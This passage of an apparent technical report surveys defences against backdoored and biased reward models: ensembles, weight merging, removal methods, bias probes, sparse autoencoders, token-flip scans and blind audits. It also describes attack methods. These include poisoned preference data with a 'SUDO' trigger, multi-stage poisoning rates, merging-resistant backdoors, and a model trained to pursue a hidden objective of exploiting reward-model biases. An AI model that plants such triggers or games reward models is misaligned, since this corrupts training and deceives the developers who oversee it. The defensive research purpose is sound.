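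The 2023 finding about shared errors still holds. The finding that separate pretraining helps has received less scrutiny, because the newer studies mostly use judge models and don't control the pretraining.

However, these correlations describe ordinary mistakes, not planted backdoors. If somebody edits one company's weights, there is no reason for another company's weights to contain the same trigger. An ensemble across base models could therefore protect much better against a tampered download than an effective number of 2 suggests. Poisoned web text is an exception, because several developers may well collect the same pages.

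Mixing base models should partly reduce inherited biases. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank their own base model's writing slightly higher than other reward models do, regardless of the preference data, and mixing should dilute this effect. It should also partly cancel the difference between Llama and Gemma that Christian and colleagues measured. But the result would only be a compromise between two developers' biases, and the team's own preference might not fall between them.

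### Combining the scores

Raw scores first need a common scale because each reward model's scale is arbitrary, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* points out. The usual method is to score a set of held-out answers with each model, then subtract that model's average from its raw scores and divide by their spread. If a model averages 12 with a spread of 4, a raw score of 16 becomes 1.

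A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can have an offset that varies by prompt, because adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to one prompt doesn't change the loss. These offsets don't affect how the mean of several models' scores ranks the answers, but they can change the ranking by median or minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores during training to limit the offsets. For a finished reward model, a team could instead subtract the model's average score on several answers to the same prompt from each answer's score.

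Suppose three reward models, A, B and C, score two answers. Someone has planted a backdoor in C's base model, and the bad answer contains the trigger.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | −1 | −2 | 9 | 2 | −1 |
| Good answer | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.17 | 1 |

The bad answer wins under the mean, because one huge score outweighs two sensible ones, but the good answer wins under the median. If B had the same compromised base as C and also gave the bad answer a 9, however, the bad answer's scores would be −1, 9 and 9. Its median would be 9, and it would win easily. A median of three tolerates only one bad member, so the team has to count how many different base models it uses rather than how many reward models.

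Capping every score at 3 would also make the mean pick the good answer in the original example, since the bad answer would average 0. With two compromised members, however, the bad answer would average 1.67 and win. Taking the minimum works in both cases, but it lets a single compromised model block any answer by giving it a low score. If the trigger appeared in the good answer and made C score it −9, the minimum would pick the bad one.

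The choice of rule seems to matter little for ordinary errors. Eisenstein and colleagues saw only small differences between the mean and the median, and found the minimum worse overall. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared several rules on school mathematics problems and found none reliably better than the mean at picking correct answers. Neither study planted a backdoor, so these results aren't evidence against using the median to protect against one.

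Disagreement between the members is a useful warning when one of them is faulty, as C's 9 would be, but it can't reveal an error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that raising an answer's true quality and lowering every model's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. If three models all give an answer a 3, the scores alone can't show whether the 3 is right or the answer is excellent and all three models are wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking (a policy earning high scores without doing better work), but the proof assumes that the members are independent draws.

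A policy can find the errors that evaluators share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, using the average verdict of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. The reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall, because the policy had found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly. In a run with a single evaluator, including the true answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts largely prevented accuracy from collapsing. A reward head can't use a true answer in quite this way, but a team could mix in some tasks with checkable answers and reward correct answers directly.

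The main drawback is that three reward models of equal size need about three times as much computing as one to score each answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computing because their members share one backbone and differ only in their heads or LoRA adapters. These may reduce ordinary reward hacking, but they are little use here because a compromised backbone would affect every member.

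### Merging weights

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, so scoring takes no extra computation. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed it as a defence and reported that it cut attack success by about 75% on average. In one test, a rare word controlled a film-review classifier every time. Averaging the classifier's weights with those of one clean model reduced the attack's success rate to 59%. Averaging with five models reduced it to 13%, close to the 9% for a clean classifier, even though four of the five had backdoors of their own.

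The most relevant result for reward models comes from Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*. They built two judges on Mistral 7B Instruct, one that scored answers from 1 to 5 and one that picked the better of two, and poisoned 10% of each judge's training data. A rare token made the scoring judge give top marks to 94% of poor answers. After the researchers averaged the two judges' weights, the merged judge gave top marks to none of 80 and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers slightly more often than before.

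That is encouraging, but zero out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Merging also helped much less with the judge that compared pairs, where attack success fell only from 95% to 59%. Before the poisoning, that judge preferred the same answers 22.5% of the time. Reward models mainly rank answers, so the pairwise result may better indicate how much merging would help them.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, give a formula that helps explain why merging works and when it can't:

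merged weights = base weights + λ × (combined changes from the base),

where λ sets how strongly the changes count. Take one weight that is 0.50 in a clean base. An attacker's fine-tune raises it to 0.70, and a clean fine-tune leaves it alone. The average is 0.60, so the backdoor has lost half its strength, which may be too little to change the output. But if the attacker altered the base itself, both fine-tunes start at 0.70, and so does their average. Merging dilutes only what someone added after the models separated.

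Dilution can't fully explain Tong and colleagues' result, because both of their judges were poisoned. Perhaps the two backdoors relied on different changes, since one had to produce a number and the other a choice. Both judges came from the same clean base, and nobody seems to have tested the defence with a compromised base or with reward heads.

Simple averaging also needs models with the same architecture and normally a common ancestor, because the weights of separately trained networks don't correspond to each other. Merging is therefore suited to cases where an adapter or third-party fine-tune is suspicious, while an ensemble is the better fit when the base itself is. Attackers can also design a backdoor with merging in mind, and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes one. Pruning weakened it under two merging methods, but attack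 success stayed above 80% under a third.

### Removing a backdoor from the weights

Pruning deletes the neurons or weights that seem to carry the backdoor. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, argue that finding these is impractical in encoders with hundreds of millions of parameters, and that pruning may badly damage the model. Base models for reward models are often at least ten times larger than these encoders.

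More recent methods edit or retrain the weights without deleting neurons. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses weight orthogonalisation, which stops a layer from adding anything to the hidden state along a chosen direction. If the unwanted direction is the first of two coordinates, an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The study compares this method, NEEDLE, with clean fine-tuning and with CROW, which perturbs the model's internal activity during training and penalises abrupt changes from one layer to the next. Each table cell gives attack success for two triggers on Gemma 3 4B, with 200 prompts per trigger.

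| Planted behaviour | No treatment | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sentiment | 100%, 100% | 22.5%, 0% | 1.5%, 0% | 3%, 0.5% |
| Refusing certain requests | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 24.5%, 1.5% | 0%, 6.5% |
| Inserting code | 98.5%, 98.5% | 98%, 95% | 2.5%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

NEEDLE and CROW both did far better than clean fine-tuning, which left four of the six backdoors almost intact. Two other methods, OSFT and BD-VAX, each eliminated some backdoors but left another working more than 90% of the time. A team that tested a method on only one backdoor could easily misjudge it.

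All of these were chat models, and the tests checked only what the models wrote, so the tests could have missed internal traces like those Huang and colleagues found. A team should therefore treat the base model before adding the reward head, then test the reward model's scores as well.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher, on clean data. Han and colleagues tried it on image encoders and reduced attack success from 81% to 28%, but accuracy fell by about 6%. It worked best when they fine-tuned the teacher first and gave the student some training on clean images. A student that started as a copy of the poisoned encoder tended to keep the backdoor, while one that started untrained learned too little.

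A team could distill a suspect reward model by training a student from a clean base on the suspect model's scores. If the trigger never appears in the data, the student has little opportunity to learn it. But the student would still learn the suspect model's ordinary preferences, so distillation is a poor remedy for inherited bias.

Latent adversarial training looks for small changes to the hidden state that would make the model misbehave, and trains the model to behave well despite them. Defenders can use it without knowing the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that it helped remove backdoors from chat models, but there seems to be no published test on a reward model with a planted backdoor. CROW is a closely related method, so its results give some reason for optimism. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on adversarial text instead of changes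 to the hidden state. The resulting models were harder for a policy to exploit, but the study was about reward hacking, not backdoors.

### Base models with published training data

A few developers publish their pretraining data as well as the weights. Examples include the Pythia models that Fulay and colleagues used and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Eisenstein and colleagues also released their 15 T5 checkpoints, which were trained on C4, a public web collection.

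Published training data makes a scanner's results much easier to interpret. Suppose a scan of the base model flags an odd phrase as a possible trigger. An auditor can search the data for the phrase and might find three ordinary articles, or 250 documents in which gibberish follows it every time. In the second case, the auditor can also find out which websites supplied the documents.

The auditor could then train one small model with those documents and another without them. Souly and colleagues' attack worked at every model size they tried, so a model with 600 million parameters might reproduce the backdoor with fairly little compute. Similar experiments could trace an inherited preference to a type of text, although a preference probably depends on far more documents than a backdoor does.

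The data is much less helpful without a candidate phrase. An auditor also has to trust that the developer trained on exactly the published files, and can't use those files to detect a later edit to the weights. Choosing a base with published data may lower quality, since the leading reward models with scoring heads in Malik and colleagues' table all came from bases whose pretraining data isn't public.

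### An order of preference

For a small team, such as the company behind Tern-RM, I would put the options in this order:

1. Start from an official release with a matching hash, and choose one with published data if it ranks the team's own test pairs well enough. This adds almost nothing to the cost of training, and replacing a doubtful base is more certain than repairing it.
2. Train a second reward model on another developer's base, with the same preference pairs. Two models can't outvote each other, but people can review the answers on which they disagree most. With a third base, the team can use the median.
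3. Mix in tasks with checkable answers. Even a small share may catch errors that all the reward models have in common.
4. Merge weights if the doubt is about an adapter or a fine-tune and clean models from the same base are available.
5. Try NEEDLE or CROW only if the team can't replace the base. A small team would struggle to show that the treatment had worked on a trigger it never found.

A large laboratory can begin by pretraining its own base, as NVIDIA did for its Nemotron 3 Ultra judge. It then controls the data and the weights, though web text can still contain poisoned examples and the laboratory's own biases remain. Next, it should build an ensemble that includes models from at least two outside bases. These models needn't be as large as the main one, since small open judges shared few errors with frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' tests. To save money, the outside models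 could score only a sample of the answers.

Removal methods should rank higher for a laboratory that trains its own base model than on the small team's list. The laboratory can plant backdoors in copies of its base, apply the removal methods, and measure the scores of reward models built from the treated copies. If an intruder later alters a base that took months to train, the laboratory will already know whether a repair is worth attempting.

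## Testing the finished reward model

Developers usually test a finished reward model on a benchmark of answer pairs, counting how often it gives the better answer the higher score. Poor accuracy is a good reason to reject a model, but developers need more than good accuracy to trust one. If no benchmark answer contains the trigger, a backdoored reward model can have exactly the same accuracy as a clean one. Two models with similar accuracy can also reward different values, as Christian and colleagues found with Gemma and Llama.

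An average score can hide even a fault that the benchmark measures directly. RM-Bench varies the formatting of right and wrong answers. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran six Llama-based reward models on it. One, built for the Tulu 3 project, had an overall accuracy of 66.5%. It was right 91.9% of the time when the correct answer had the better formatting. When the wrong answer did, it was right 33.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

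The tests below go roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding. For Tern-RM, they should use the 4-bit copy.

### Changing one thing at a time

A paired edit changes one attribute of an answer, such as its length, and leaves the rest alone. The tester scores both versions and averages the difference over many prompts:

bias strength = average of [r(x, answer with the attribute) − r(x, answer without it)].

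Raw scores have no fixed meaning, so the tester also needs to know how far apart the scores of good and bad answers usually are. A shift of 0.4 is large if that gap is 0.5 but small if it is 8. The tester can avoid this problem by counting how often the edited version scores higher than the original.

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) had a reward model choose between two copies of an answer that differed only in the short statement of identity placed in front. An unbiased model would choose each copy half the time. The results below are for a model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on questions from a Reddit legal advice forum, with upvotes as the preference labels.

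| First copy begins | Second copy begins | First copy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79% |
| "I am black." | "I am hispanic." | 82% |
| "I am hispanic." | "I am white." | 73% |
| "I am a woman." | No statement | 99% |
| "I am a man." | No statement | 93% |

The same model agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, close to the best published result for that data. The prefixes could also change which of two different answers scored higher. When the worse answer had the female prefix, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points if the better answer had the male prefix and by 18 points if it had no prefix.

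Answers that stated any identity beat answers that stated none, so comparing a prefixed answer with a plain one would exaggerate the preference for a particular group. Kumar and colleagues chose artificial prefixes to isolate the effect, and real answers seldom begin that way. Their reward model also read both answers in one input, whereas most reward models score each answer separately.

The researchers repeated the test with seven base models, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on the same legal-advice data. All seven reward models had large gender and racial biases, and the researchers conclude that the biases came from the preference data. If so, switching to another base model would not have helped, and a team should find out whether the data is the source before switching. Adding modified examples to the training data did reduce the bias.

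Dialect is harder to edit because it runs through the whole answer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared texts in White Mainstream English with versions in African American Language, some translated by machine and some written by people. Reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and often scored them below the mainstream versions. A company like Tern-RM's owner could use the same test to check whether an answer loses points for matching a customer's way of speaking.

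In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and still found already known biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found preferences for the styles of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answers.

Results depend on the topic as well. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 3.1 8B, which was then first on RewardBench 2. Turning text into a list changed the model's score by 0.02 on average across a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 when users asked for a how-to guide. A list may well be better in a how-to guide, so the larger change isn't necessarily a fault. But a team that tested only the broad mixture would have concluded that lists made no difference.

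Paired edits can only test attributes that somebody has thought of, so a pass covers only the attributes, topics and wording that the team tried.

### Having a language model propose the biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's main contribution is a way to search for biases that nobody has listed. It needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights:

1. Choose a topic, collect answers from several language models, and score them. Show the answers and scores to another language model, and ask what the high-scoring ones have in common.
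2. Have a model rewrite answers so that each suggested attribute is present in one version and absent from the other, with as few other changes as possible.
3. Score both versions, and ask a judge model which is better. Keep the attributes that the reward model favours and the judge doesn't.
4. Ask for variations on the best candidates, and repeat.
5. Test the survivors on new prompts, using three different rewriting models in case one of them introduces its own habits.

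Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidates for the Skywork model, and 10 held up on a final set of unseen prompts. In the strangest, the model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words when users asked for political opinions. The search found this by accident, starting from a typing error in one sampled answer. The error led the language model to generate spelling mistakes as a feature to test, and the reward model scored them lower. Later variations used repeated words, then extra spaces, then triple spaces.

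More worryingly, when users asked about events that never happened, the reward model scored answers higher if they included a made-up quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues then added false but plausible details, which raised the score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the false version only 16% of the time.

Some of the 10 biases are debatable. One is advising people to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing them distress, which many people would consider reasonable. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a "bias" here partly means a disagreement between two AI models. The researchers removed candidates they thought people wouldn't mind, but a team should still consider its own product when reading the final list.

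He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They tested each explanation by checking whether adding the supposed cause to the losing answer raised its score, and whether removing it from the winning answer lowered that answer's score. They used the explanations that passed as good examples for further training and those that failed as bad ones.

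For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Most of the trained explainer's explanations still failed for all three reward models in the study, so an explanation from this kind of tool is a hypothesis to test. The tests are also noisy, because a rewrite may change more than intended. He et al. mention a partial remedy from Reber et al. (2024), who rewrite an answer twice so that both versions being compared contain the changes the rewriting model tends to introduce.

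The explainer and some filtering used only 50 answer pairs to find six suspected biases in a reward model built on Mistral 7B. They included padding, grander vocabulary, repeating the user's details, and adding a precise-looking margin of uncertainty. One rewrite only changed "can expect" to "should expect", which sounds firmer but adds no information.

He and colleagues then trained the reward model on new pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features. Its accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases. The targeted data helped more on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, where it raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

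Automated search looks for patterns in ordinary answers, so it is a poor way to find a backdoor. It can also miss any bias that the judge shares.

### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

Each number in a hidden state usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the hidden state into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. It is trained to reconstruct the original hidden state from the few features that aren't zero. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as bold text or medical advice.

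Zhang, Shi and colleagues built a reward model, SARM, on top of such features. They cut a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer, attached a sparse autoencoder, and trained a reward head on the features:

score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …,

where z is how active a feature is and w is its weight. In the largest version there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. An auditor can therefore list what contributed to any score. A feature for calculation and programming had a positive weight, for example, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of good answers to safety prompts and left other scores nearly unchanged. This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than the ordinary reward models in the comparison, so the transparency didn't cost accuracy.

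The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o wrote each name after reading text that activated the feature, and the feature it described as ethical considerations was also active on a routine sentence inviting the user to ask more questions. SARM is also a new reward model, so it doesn't help a team inspect one it already has.

SteerRM works on existing reward models. Sun, Yu and colleagues made 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one with Markdown formatting (bold text, headings and lists) and one without. They found the 10 features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero during scoring. The average accuracy of the six reward models rose by 7.3 percentage points when the wrong answer had the better formatting and fell by 5.1 points when the correct answer did, as one would expect if the models had been relying on formatting.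 A cruder method, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain text from the hidden state, removed so much other information that overall accuracy dropped to between 48% and 60%.

The autoencoders, already trained on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well only in the first 10 of 32 layers. In later layers, reward training seems to have changed the representation too much. A team that reuses the base model's autoencoders can therefore inspect less than a third of the network, and that portion excludes the layers nearest the score.

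Formatting features from one reward model also worked in five others with the same base. Sun, Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias comes from shared representations rather than each model's training. The results suggest that the base model supplies the features and preference training determines how much they affect the reward. In the Tulu reward model, the edit borrowed from the first model raised accuracy from 34% to 62% when the wrong answer had better formatting, but cut it from 92% to 54% when the correct answer did. Overall accuracy fell by more than 6 points, so even an edit that transfers needs to be tested on each reward model.

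Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the network alone and edit only the reward head. For each attribute on a list, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, they find the direction C in which the hidden state tends to move as the attribute becomes stronger. They then subtract part of that direction from the head's weights w:

new w = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C,

where λ sets the strength of the edit. Take a head with two weights, (3, 1), and a length direction of (1, 1). Moving the hidden state one step in that direction adds 3 + 1 = 4 to the score. With λ = 1, the new weights are (1, −1), and the same step adds nothing. With λ = 0.5 they are (2, 0), and it adds 2.

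For each new dataset, the method picks the attributes that most influence the scores, without using preference labels. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench and by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The largest gain was 18 points, on a set of human votes in which style and preference conflicted, but the edited models still averaged only 51% on that set, about the same as guessing.

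BiasReducer can correct only the attributes on its list. SteerRM likewise needs pairs that isolate a known bias, and Fein and colleagues found that simple linear edits fail to correct some biases. Searching the features for unknown biases is harder. An earlier project, *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, did not find all the features that affected the reward, and the researchers doubted that the method would pick out unknown false cues from a large dataset.

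The autoencoder might have no feature for a planted trigger. Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary web text, and an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for a phrase that is absent from its training data. This is an inference, since none of these studies planted a backdoor. Editing the reward head also wouldn't remove a trigger from the layers beneath it, though it might happen to weaken the trigger's effect on the score.

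### Searching the scores for a trigger

Most backdoor scans need text output, but a reward head's scores are simpler to measure. The procedure below adapts the token look-up in ToxScreen to reward scores. It is a proposal, not an established test, so the numbers are only illustrative.

1. Collect 150 prompts, each with a clearly good and a clearly bad answer that the reward model already ranks correctly.
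2. Add a few hundred harmless strings to the bad answers, one at a time, and count how often the bad answer overtakes the good one. Suppose this happens 4% of the time.
3. Do the same with every candidate string, and rank the candidates by their number of flips.
4. Retest the leaders on 150 new pairs.

At a 4% chance rate, a harmless string should flip about 6 of the 150 pairs. A string that flips 135 is clearly suspicious, even without a statistical test. Counts in between are harder to judge. For one string chosen in advance, 11 or more flips would be surprising, because chance alone produces that many only 3.9% of the time. But a search through a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would turn up about 5,000 harmless tokens that flip 11 or more pairs.

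The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of candidates. With a 5% limit and 128,000 candidate tokens, a token passes only if chance would produce a result as extreme less than once in 2.5 million tries.

| Candidates | Flips needed out of 150 | Harmless strings expected to reach 11 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.04 |
| 24,000 | 21 | 940 |
| 128,000 | 22 | 5,000 |

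Correcting for 128,000 tokens instead of one only doubles the threshold, to 22 flips, because large numbers of flips are so improbable by chance. A trigger that flips 20% of pairs would still reach 22 about 96% of the time. One that flips 10% would reach it only about 5% of the time, so finding weaker triggers takes more pairs. If the team tests the 50 tokens with the most flips on the second set of pairs, the threshold there is 16.

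These figures assume that all harmless strings have the same 4% chance, which isn't quite true. Some words will raise scores because the reward model rewards confidence or politeness. In SteerRM's test, adding small polite phrases to the rejected answers cut one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. A string that passes the threshold therefore has a real effect, but somebody didn't necessarily plant it. Testing the string on a reward model trained on the same pairs from another base would help to distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary bias.

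Comparing a reward model with others can show whether a preference is peculiar to it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test for bias toward the keyword "AI", in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote similar answers to 1,000 prompts with and without the word. The study's reward model preferred the version with the keyword 76.9% of the time. Four outside reward models, including SARM, more often preferred the version without it, so the preference was peculiar to the study's model.

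Each trial takes less computation than in ToxScreen because the model generates no text, but testing every two-token phrase is still impractical. The team should therefore add longer candidates from scans of the base model, odd strings in the preference data, and the names of the company's own products and competitors. It should also try the candidates in good answers and in prompts. The search will still miss a trigger that is a topic, a style, or a phrase not on the list.

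### Blind audits

None of these tests has a known detection rate for the faults a team fears most. A team can estimate one by planting a fault and seeing whether people who don't know what it is can find it.

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025, on a language model rather than a reward model. Its researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing exploitable biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model's hidden objective became to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew the rating was a mistake. In further tests, it also exploited biases that the second stage had left out.

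Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, using a mix of sparse autoencoders, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which didn't find it, was the only one without access to the weights and training data. One exercise with four teams can't show which kind of access mattered, but it is a reason for a company to ask a supplier for more than a way to submit answers and receive scores. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model and its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other groups can practise this kind of audit.

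The same design would suit reward models and be cheaper. One person would train several copies of Tern-RM, some with a planted trigger, some with a planted preference and some with neither, and colleagues would run their usual tests without knowing which is which. Wang and colleagues did a version of this when they injected artificial biases to see how many their search would recover. Colleagues could also practise detecting inherited values on the checkpoints that Christian and colleagues have published from their controlled training runs, because the base-model difference in them is already known.

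A successful audit exercise shows that a team can find faults like the planted ones, but a real attacker may do something nobody in the exercise thought of. A team that knows it is in an exercise will also probably look harder than usual.

### How far to trust interpretability

Two of the leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on problems where it can make measurable progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic now uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text to support monitors it runs in production, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary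 line of defence.

Lindsey also explains that the work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. A reward head never writes out its reasoning and returns only a number. Examining the model's internals is the only way to learn how it reached a score, rather than just what changes the score.

For now, interpretability is much better at confirming a fault than at ruling one out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". If a formatting feature drives Tern-RM's scores and switching it off corrects the rankings, the company has good evidence of a bias, but it learns very little about whether the model has a trigger by inspecting a thousand features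 and finding nothing odd.

### What a pass allows a team to claim

A useful claim specifies which copy was tested, on which inputs, and how large an effect the test could have detected. Suppose the company gets these results for the 4-bit Tern-RM.

| Result | What the company can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the dialect of one answer altered the ranking in 4 of 400 pairs | This change probably matters in fewer than 2.5% of such cases | Other dialects and topics |
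| An automated search of 20 topics confirmed no bias | The search found nothing on those topics | Rare inputs; biases the judge shares |
| No feature on the inspected list had a suspicious weight | The listed features look normal | Unlabelled features; layers the autoencoder fits badly |
| No single token flipped 22 of 150 pairs | A token that flips 20% of pairs would very probably have shown up | Phrases, topics, styles and weaker triggers |
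| Auditors found 7 of 8 planted faults | They find most faults of these kinds | Other kinds of fault; the true rate could be as low as 53% |

The company could say that it found no single-token trigger above a stated strength, and that its auditors usually find faults of certain kinds, but even together these results don't show that Tern-RM has no backdoor. They may be enough for a model that ranks replies about late parcels. A company whose reward model will train an agent with access to customers' accounts should want stronger evidence, and might also train on a second base model.

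## What a flawed reward model does to the model it trains

A policy learns only from the scores of its own answers. If Tern-RM overrates a phrase that the company's support chatbot never uses, the flaw may not affect the chatbot. But a slight preference for a phrase it uses often could change thousands of replies.

### When a fault reaches the policy

Suppose a fault adds a bonus b to the score of one kind of answer, and all other answers score the same. If the starting policy gives that kind of answer with probability p, the tilted-policy formula makes its probability after training

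p · e^(βb) / (1 − p + p · e^(βb)).

With β = 1 and a bonus of 5, e^(βb) is about 148.

| Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 |

With a lighter penalty of β = 20, the formula's multiplier is e^100, so even the one-in-a-million answer would get nearly all of the probability. But training can reinforce an answer only after the policy has written it. Nemotron 3 Nano's training steps had 2,048 answers each, so an answer with a probability of 0.001 would turn up about twice per step. One with a probability of 0.000001 would turn up about once in 490 steps, and training might well be over by then.

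The fault also has to change how answers to the same prompt compare. If a trigger in the prompt adds 5 to every answer's score, the bonus cancels out, both in GRPO and in the formula. A prompt trigger therefore matters only if it changes the ranking of the answers and appears in some training prompts.

### Poisoned preference data

The first experiments planted the flaw in the preference data. In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who supplies both a reward model and the training procedure. They poisoned 10% of the data for a small reward model built on DistilBERT, then used that model to train GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. With the trigger in the prompt, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The task made this easier because the policy had only two sensible answers to choose from.

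Open-ended chat proved harder. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to some prompts and labels the more harmful answer as better. They added scoring heads to Llama 2 and trained the resulting reward models on about 42,500 pairs. The table shows how often the reward models scored the safer answer higher.

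| Pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 77% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 43% | 75% | 45% |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | 77% | 29% |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | 75% | 28% |

About 212 poisoned pairs were enough to break the reward model, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not reveal the damage. Backdooring the policy took about ten times as many. Policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters both responded harmfully to the trigger once the attacker had poisoned 5% of the pairs. Poisoning 3% was enough if the policy was trained for two passes instead of one, although the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor barely extended to other harmful topics.

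The attack is difficult mainly because the policy writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, so the attacker can influence only the prompts and the scores. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF is robust to bad labels because human annotators often disagree anyway. Even the 5% figure depends on conditions that favour the attacker, since the developer reused the poisoned prompts for reinforcement learning and nobody checked the labels.

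The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the preference data. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned examples in an earlier round of fine-tuning, and both the policy and the reward model started from the resulting model. They report that the attack works without this step, but a later study found that early poisoning can make a large difference.

### Poisoning more than one stage

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the two training stages of Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, both separately and together. In the first stage, the model learned from 24,500 example conversations, 4,500 of which were refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The researchers then trained a reward model and used it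 for reinforcement learning with PPO, an older method than GRPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | Almost gone |
| None | 5% | Almost none |
| 2% | 5% | Strong in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, absent at 1.7 billion |

A developer who tested either attack alone would have concluded that it was harmless. The middle row is somewhat uncertain, because the paper labels that chart as showing the 1.7-billion-parameter model but elsewhere describes that model as resistant to the combined attack.

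The arithmetic above suggests that the combination works because poisoned fine-tuning makes the harmful answer common when the trigger is present, which gives reinforcement learning examples to reinforce. The poisoned reward model then rewards that answer, where a clean one would penalise it. But the two attacks seem to need the same trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger at each stage, with somewhat lower poisoning rates, neither trigger had much effect on the policy trained with PPO.

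In the same experiments, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, was easier to poison. One model complied with 93% of requests containing the trigger after DPO with 1.5% of the pairs poisoned and no earlier attack. But DPO on clean pairs suppressed a backdoor from the first stage, and a poisoned reward model did not revive it afterwards.

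Clean reinforcement learning removes little of an agent's own backdoor, as *Kerkoporta* (2026) also found with a coding agent. Sanderson and colleagues had more success, possibly because they rewarded harmless answers, which directly counteracts a backdoor that produces harmful ones.

Doing without a reward model isn't a complete solution either. Training that rewards only checkable answers uses no preference data, so Sanderson and colleagues consider it essentially immune to poisoned preferences. But *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small amount of poisoned training data could still plant a backdoor that bypassed the model's safety training.

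### Image generators

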